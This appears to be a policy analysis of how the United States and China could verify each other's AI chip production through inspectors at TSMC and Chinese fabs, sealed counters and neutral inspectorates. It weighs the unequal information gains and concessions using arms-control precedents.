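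Taipei would probably accept American inspectors more readily than other foreigners, given the visits of the 1970s. They could help Washington check its own declaration, but China would learn only what Washington chose to pass on. TSMC might also worry about Intel, a competitor in which the US government bought a stake of about 10% in August 2025.

Neutral inspectors are closest to the nuclear precedent and would give China the most evidence. The IAEA lets a host reject a proposed inspector, and a similar rule would let Taipei keep out Chinese nationals. Qualified people would be hard to find because many of the best chip engineers outside the United States, China and Taiwan work for TSMC's competitors or suppliers in South Korea, Japan or the Netherlands. TSMC has already lost secrets to an employee of a Japanese supplier. Retired engineers with limits on their later employment might be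 a reasonable compromise.

Sealed counters would reduce the number of visits but not eliminate them. If TSMC received several identical devices and Beijing chose at random which one to install, Chinese experts could take the others apart in a third country. Someone would still have to confirm that TSMC had installed the right one and that no wafers were bypassing it. The X-ray station proposed earlier would contain a processor made by each government. In a TSMC packaging hall, a Chinese processor would handle scans of Nvidia's newest chips, so Taipei and Washington would both insist that it have no outside connection.

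Counting chips as they arrive in the United States is the only way to check much of TSMC's Taiwanese output without Taipei's consent, and the number of shipments is manageable. Nvidia sells many of its chips in server racks that hold 72 each. If all of the 5.9 million chips in Epoch AI's 2026 estimate reached the United States in such racks, inspectors would have to check about 225 racks a day. If the racks came through a few designated warehouses, Chinese inspectors could examine a random sample.

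A count of chips arriving at American ports would miss those sent to data centers that American companies run abroad. The count could therefore support a limit on computing power inside the United States, but not a limit on what American companies own or what TSMC makes. It would be more useful alongside a declaration of TSMC's exports by destination. If TSMC declared 400,000 chips shipped to the United States in a month and inspectors found 430,000, either the declaration was too low or another supplier had made the other 30,000.

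Chinese inspectors could start soonest in Arizona, because Washington could admit them under its own authority. They would see the start and end of wafer production, but not the packaging of most of the dies, which would happen in Taiwan. The inspections would mainly be useful as a trial, letting the two governments test counters and rules for visitors on a TSMC process before asking Taipei to accept anything similar in Taiwan.

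Combining these options looks more promising than relying on any one of them. Neutral inspectors could install and maintain the counters in Taiwan, while chip shipments arriving in the United States would provide a separate check. The legal basis could be a three-way agreement between the inspecting body and the two unofficial offices that signed the 2014 nuclear agreement. Beijing would receive the totals from the inspecting body and would not have to sign anything with Taipei. The inspecting body could list plants by company and address, and add a footnote saying that it takes no position on Taiwan's status.

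Beijing may find inspections of TSMC harder to tolerate than the nuclear inspections, because it would rely on the results to judge how much computing power its main rival had. Taipei would probably ask to help write the inspection rules and ask that China have no veto over its plants.

The agreement would also need rules for when inspectors can't reach the island. Chinese military exercises around Taiwan could close its airspace for days. If production had to stop whenever monitoring did, Beijing could shut down TSMC's AI lines by keeping the inspectors away. Production should therefore continue during an interruption, with the counters still recording. Inspectors should check the seals and stocks when they return.

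## Why equal inspection rights bring unequal gains

If Taipei agreed to inspections, and American and Chinese inspectors got the same access to each other's plants, the Americans would still learn more, because Washington knows much less about Chinese chip production than Beijing knows about production on the US side.

### Measuring what each side learns

A simple measure is the ratio of a government's uncertainty before inspection to its uncertainty afterwards:

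information gain = uncertainty before ÷ uncertainty after

A government's gain is its margin of error before inspections divided by its margin of error afterward, so a government that learns nothing has a gain of 1. Suppose the United States knows Chinese output to within 50%, China knows US-side output to within 10%, and inspections bring both figures to 5%. The United States then has a gain of 10 and China has a gain of 2.

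These starting percentages are assumptions, but the 50% for China roughly fits the published estimates. The range for Huawei's 2026 output that Feith cites, 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents, extends 44% either side of its midpoint. Epoch AI's estimate is higher still, so the actual uncertainty may exceed 50%.

Counting in chips reverses the result. The table below uses Epoch's figure for Huawei and the Institute for Progress's figure for the US side, both in B300-equivalents.

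| | What Washington learns about Huawei | What Beijing learns about the US side |
|---|---|---|
| Output in 2026 | 260,000 | 6,890,000 |
| Uncertainty before | 130,000 (50%) | 689,000 (10%) |
| Uncertainty after | 13,000 (5%) | 344,500 (5%) |
| Information gain | 10 | 2 |
| Reduction in uncertainty | 117,000 | 344,500 |

Inspections let Beijing account for almost three times as many additional chips as Washington, but still leave Beijing with many more that it can't account for. The remaining 345,000 B300-equivalents are more than either group's estimate of Huawei's entire output for the year.

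A government that worries about the overall balance of computing power should measure its uncertainty about the other side's output as a percentage. Each government can find out its own side's output fairly well, so before inspections Beijing would know the ratio between the two outputs to within about 10%, and Washington only to within about 50%. If a government worries instead about a secret AI project, it should measure the uncertainty in chips, because the project would need about the same number whoever ran it. Even if Chinese inspectors could estimate American output to within 5%, they could not rule out a secret project several times larger than 100,000 chips, the top of Baker's range for a serious violation.

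Both gains also depend on inspectors reaching the right plants. If undeclared Chinese fabs might add a fifth to the declared total, Washington's remaining uncertainty would be about 25%, and its gain would fall from ten to two. If Taiwan stayed out, Beijing's gain would be close to one.

### Chips made before the first inspection

Monitoring new production reveals very little about older chips, because counters record only the chips that pass them after installation. Inspectors could ask for a fab's old production logs, but the host would have written those with no inspectors present. They also could not estimate past production from current output, because yields change and AI chips use only a small share of an advanced fab's capacity. Outsiders don't even know how many of Huawei's 910B chips came from SMIC and how many from TSMC, as a speaker in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*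 points out.

Chips already in China would greatly reduce what Washington gains at first. Epoch AI estimates that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, a range of about 655,000 either side of the midpoint. Huawei's estimated 2026 output is 880,000. The table below adds the two uncertainties, assuming that Huawei's output stays constant, all the errors run in the same direction, and the smuggled chips keep working.

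| What Washington wants to know | Uncertainty without inspections | Uncertainty with inspections | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year of new output | 440,000 | 44,000 | 10 |
| Smuggled chips plus one year of output | 1,095,000 | 699,000 | 1.6 |
| Smuggled chips plus five years of output | 2,855,000 | 875,000 | 3.3 |

The gain would approach ten only as the old chips wore out or became obsolete. MIRI's draft treaty puts the life of an AI chip at a few years, so the problem would shrink over that time. But the agreement would be least reliable in its first years, when trust between the two governments would also be lowest.

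Beijing would have a similar problem. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace most of the world's AI chips to their owners but would still miss about a million, which they take as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. They think even a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents could escape detection if a government were actively hiding it.

MIRI's draft proposes searching several years of sales records from chip designers, server makers and distributors to find older chips. Foreign inspectors would check samples of the records. Governments could also buy chips from owners who come forward, which might bring in small private holdings but not a state's secret reserve.

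The sales records are one of the few places where equal rights would favor China, because they would probably help Chinese inspectors more than American ones. Nvidia knows who bought most of its chips, but American inspectors tracing a smuggled chip may get no further than a front company.

### What earlier negotiations suggest

The United States has offered equal access to a more secretive rival before. In July 1955 President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange military blueprints and allow unlimited reconnaissance flights over each other's territory. Boulden writes in *Open Skies* that the proposal was meant partly to test whether the Soviet Union was serious about disarmament and partly to reduce Soviet secrecy.

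According to the Stimson Center, Eisenhower reasoned that the United States had more to gain than to lose from mutual transparency because the Soviet Union was a closed society. The Fulcrum adds that American surveillance technology was better, so equal surveillance flights would have given Washington far more useful intelligence.

Moscow refused the Open Skies plan. *Open Skies vs. Closed Doors*, a contemporary article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, argued that Washington's commitment to the plan had become a handicap in disarmament talks and a bargaining asset for the Russians. An American offer of equal access to chip plants could backfire in the same way if Beijing saw it as a plan to learn about China.

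Washington might also misread a Chinese refusal of inspections. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors in Iraq because he feared that what they learned would help the United States overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that he was hiding weapons, but he no longer had any.

Coe and Vaynman's explanation for the rarity of arms control is that monitoring must reveal enough to catch cheating without giving the inspecting state too much of a military advantage. Their model has one state that might arm and another that watches it. They find that a deal can work without any inspections if

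$\delta[\lambda + \tau(1-\lambda)]S \ge -k + \delta\lambda(W - V)$

The left side is the expected penalty for cheating. *S* is the value the deal creates, which the cheat stands to lose. In any period, a secret program succeeds, and so becomes obvious, with probability *λ*. If it has not yet succeeded, outsiders detect it with probability *τ*. The right side is the temptation to cheat. *W* is what the state could get in a conflict once armed, *V* is what it gets if the deal collapses, and *k* is the cost of the program. The factor *δ* discounts the future.

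For chips, *τ* is much higher on the US side, because a large secret increase in TSMC's output would be hard to reconcile with company accounts. Beijing could therefore partly enforce a limit without inspectors, as the naval powers did in the 1920s, when battleships were too big to build in secret. Washington couldn't do the same for Chinese output. Equal inspections would thus benefit Washington, which badly needs them, more than Beijing, at least for detecting large violations. Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that their main results hold when both states can arm, which is closer to the case of chips.

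Governments that are easy to observe can still worry about inspections. Between the world wars, American officials thought visits "would lose us more by the information we might give out". They particularly feared what Japan might discover about the defenses of the Philippines. In 1951 a CIA report examined which superpower would gain more from "collateral" information, meaning what inspectors learn beyond what they came to check. It recommended limiting inspections to protect American secrets, even though there was no other way to confirm Soviet compliance.

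Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, looked for the same problem across 24 military technologies. They found that agreements almost never emerged when the military version of a technology was hard to tell from the civilian one and the technology also had many other military and economic uses. Inspectors then need a lot of access and see a lot that is unrelated to the agreement. Military and civilian nuclear technology are also hard to tell apart, but nuclear technology has few other uses, and states have accepted intrusive inspections of it.

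A logic fab meets both conditions if the distinction is between AI chips and other chips, whereas TSMC's advanced packaging lines handle little besides AI chips. This theory therefore also implies that human inspectors are better suited to packaging plants and instruments to fabs.

### What each side gives up

Inspections would reveal more about each side than its production figures. The last column of this table is a judgment based on what inspectors could see in a plant and how each government could use that information.

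| Concession | US side | China | Who probably gives up more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know-how | Machine types and layout at TSMC and the memory makers | Methods for making 7-nanometer chips without EUV machines | US side |
| Exposure of bottlenecks | Reliance on some Chinese materials | Shortages of memory, spare parts and foreign tools | China |
| Useful ambiguity | Little, since companies publish so much | Rivals' doubts about how many chips Huawei makes | China |
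| Sovereignty | Chinese inspectors at a few plants on American soil | American inspectors at perhaps 20 or 30 plants | China |
| Consent from third parties | Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, which would want something in return | Mainly the owners of a few Korean and Taiwanese plants | US side |

In the early 1930s, British officials risked losing a useful ambiguity if they accepted inspections, according to Coe and Vaynman. The Admiralty objected partly because stocks of war material had become dangerously low, which was tolerable only while other countries didn't know. If France saw "the bareness of the cupboard", it might stop believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

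Disclosure could hurt Beijing whether Huawei's output is low or high. If Huawei is making only 62,000 B300-equivalents a year, Washington would conclude that its export controls are working and would have less reason to offer concessions. If Huawei is making 260,000 or more, American officials would have a strong argument for tighter controls.

*Verification for International AI Governance* identifies three things that affect how much security a state loses through inspections: how sensitive the information is, how much of it is irrelevant to the agreement, and how much the other side could have learned anyway. By the third test, the US side gives up little when it declares its output, because Beijing already has a good estimate, while China gives up much more by declaring its own. The US side has more to lose on know-how, because neither TSMC's recipes nor SMIC's are public and TSMC's are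 worth more.

Better instruments would make this exchange more unequal. A sealed counter protects know-how, which is mainly a concern for the US side, but it is designed to report total output to the other government. If counters replaced most visits, TSMC would risk very little, while China would still have to reveal its output. Beijing might then ask for something in return.

### Equal remaining uncertainty

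Instead of equal access, the two governments could agree on how much uncertainty each should have left. They would first have to choose whether to measure that uncertainty as a percentage or as a quantity of computing power. If both had to be accurate to within 5%, Washington would need much more access than Beijing, because it starts out knowing less. If both had to be accurate to within 50,000 B300-equivalents, Beijing would need more access. Chinese inspectors would have to know US-side output to within 0.7%, while American inspectors could be wrong about Huawei's by 19%.

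China could object to the percentage version because it would have to open its plants to more inspection based on what Washington says it knows. Nobody outside the US government can check how much American intelligence already knows, so Washington could understate it to get more access. China would also still be unable to see an amount of production larger than Huawei's annual output.

American officials would have an equally good objection to the chip version. It would require near-perfect monitoring of TSMC's plants, which Washington doesn't control, while China could satisfy it with fairly loose checks.

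No technical calculation can settle how much uncertainty is acceptable. American and Soviet negotiators disagreed in 1963 over how many inspections a ban on underground nuclear tests would need, and both sides' numbers were political judgments, according to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests. Chip negotiators could similarly leave out whatever they find hardest to count, which might be older chips.

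A limit measured in chips makes more sense if the purpose is to prevent secret projects. A counter can easily be accurate to within 0.7%, but it is much harder to be equally sure that no chips bypass it.

### More inspections where less is known

Under this remedy, both governments would follow the same formula but could receive different numbers of visits. The formula might divide 60 visits a year in proportion to the uncertainty before inspection. If that uncertainty is measured in percentages (50 for China and 10 for the US side), American inspectors would make 50 visits to China, and Chinese inspectors would make 10 to plants on the US side. If it is measured in chips (130,000 for China and 689,000 for the US side), American inspectors would make about 10 visits and Chinese inspectors about 50.

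Beijing would presumably reject the first split for treating China as the suspect and giving Washington five times as many chances to look for sanctions targets. Washington would object to the second because most of the 50 visits would go to TSMC and the Korean memory makers, whose know-how is the most valuable. MIRI's draft allows different methods at different data centers to protect sensitive sites, but acknowledges in its notes that this could hurt the agreement if governments saw it as unfair.

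One advantage of basing visits on percentage uncertainty is that China could reduce the number it received by publishing more information, such as audited sales figures from Huawei. A version that looks fairer would ignore what each side knew at the start. Each plant would get the same small number of routine visits, and unexplained gaps in its material balance would trigger more.

### Opening in stages

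Each side could begin with one or two plants and add others as trust grew. The nuclear record is encouraging, since Baker found that all the strongest verification systems followed weaker ones. International inspections covered research reactors before they covered all of a country's nuclear facilities, and the superpowers inspected intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. MIRI's draft describes a similar path, in which Washington and Beijing would start with limited declarations, move to annual confidential disclosures and then test verification methods together before adopting the full agreement.

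The danger for China is that Washington could stop the inspections halfway. Beijing learns the most from plants in Taiwan, which would probably open last because they need Taipei's consent. By then American inspectors might already have seen SMIC's main fabs, and China could not take that knowledge back. Beijing would therefore want information it doesn't already have, such as TSMC's exact output of AI dies, in return for each Chinese plant opened early.

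Washington's main worry would be that delay gives China time to hide chips. MIRI raises this problem about its own staged plan for registering data centers. The plan covers clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day but allows two years for the smallest ones. If monitoring at the plants were delayed by six months, Huawei could make about 750,000 unmonitored chips, on Epoch's 2026 estimate. Nvidia would make nearly 3 million in the same time, so Beijing could raise the same objection.

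Both governments could reduce the problem by separating recording from disclosure. Counters at every declared plant could start on the first day and keep their totals under seal, and the governments could release the totals in stages. Both sides would have to build and authenticate the counters before the agreement began.

### Payment in chips or tools

Washington could compensate China for its greater loss of secrecy by selling it chips or chipmaking machines, but recent chip sales are discouraging. The Trump administration approved exports of Nvidia's H200 in December 2025, but Feith says China had received none as of April, possibly because Beijing was resisting. He suggests that some Chinese officials may want the country's companies to use Huawei's chips, while others may be holding out for better American ones. In *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, Stan (2026)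 says the licensed chips were still not being shipped in September.

Beijing has good reason to distrust this kind of compensation. Washington could stop the chip sales at any time and still keep what its inspectors had learned. Chinese companies that built their systems around Nvidia's chips would also be more vulnerable to a cutoff.

The American objection is that the payment would strengthen the rival the agreement is supposed to restrain. The Council on Foreign Relations considers the H200 far better for training AI than any other chip available in China. Selling China 100,000 of them would add computing power equal to about 11% of Huawei's estimated 2026 output. Critics might also object that Washington would be making concessions in return for promises it couldn't check. Yang (2025) made this complaint about that year's trade truce, arguing that American concessions were transparent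 and measurable while Chinese pledges were vague and hard to monitor.

Beijing would probably value chipmaking machines more than chips, but Washington would find it harder to supply them. A machine can make chips for many years, even after China leaves the agreement, so MIRI's draft has stricter rules for equipment sales than for chip sales.

The two governments have so far kept chip export controls out of their AI talks. The controls were not discussed when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in September, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). A smaller concession might be easier to negotiate. Washington could allow foreign engineers to service existing machines at declared Chinese plants for as long as inspections there continued. This would still help SMIC, but it would add no machines,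 and each side could easily see whether the other was complying.

### Neutral inspectors

A neutral inspectorate could keep most collateral information from both governments. If the governments exchanged declarations and the inspectors reported only whether each was accurate, neither government would learn about the other's machines or shortages. But Washington would still learn China's total output, so its information gain would remain ten against China's two.

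The inspectorate could also keep the totals secret. Suppose an agreement limited Huawei to 300,000 B300-equivalents a year. The inspectors could confirm that output was below the limit without saying whether it was 62,000 or 260,000, and China would still benefit from the ambiguity about its output. This would work for a limit on production, but not for an agreement meant to let each side count the other's chips.

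China's best objection is the precedent of Iraq, where, according to Coe and Vaynman, the CIA penetrated UN inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Beijing would have reason to fear something similar. Banning American staff would not be enough to remove that fear, because many of the engineers qualified to inspect a fab come from countries allied with the United States.

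Washington would have to rely on a body that China helped to govern, and might get no warning of a violation if Beijing could delay or soften a finding. The parallel national checks in MIRI's draft would reduce that risk, but they would also let each country's inspectors pick up much of the incidental knowledge about the other's plants that neutral inspectors were supposed to keep from them.

Like the IAEA, a neutral inspectorate would depend on tips from national intelligence agencies to find undeclared plants. If most of the tips came from Washington, inspectors would spend more time searching in China, even under rules that treated both countries the same. The inspectorate could require evidence from a second source before acting on a tip. That would make it harder for either government to direct the inspectors, but would give a secret plant more time to operate.
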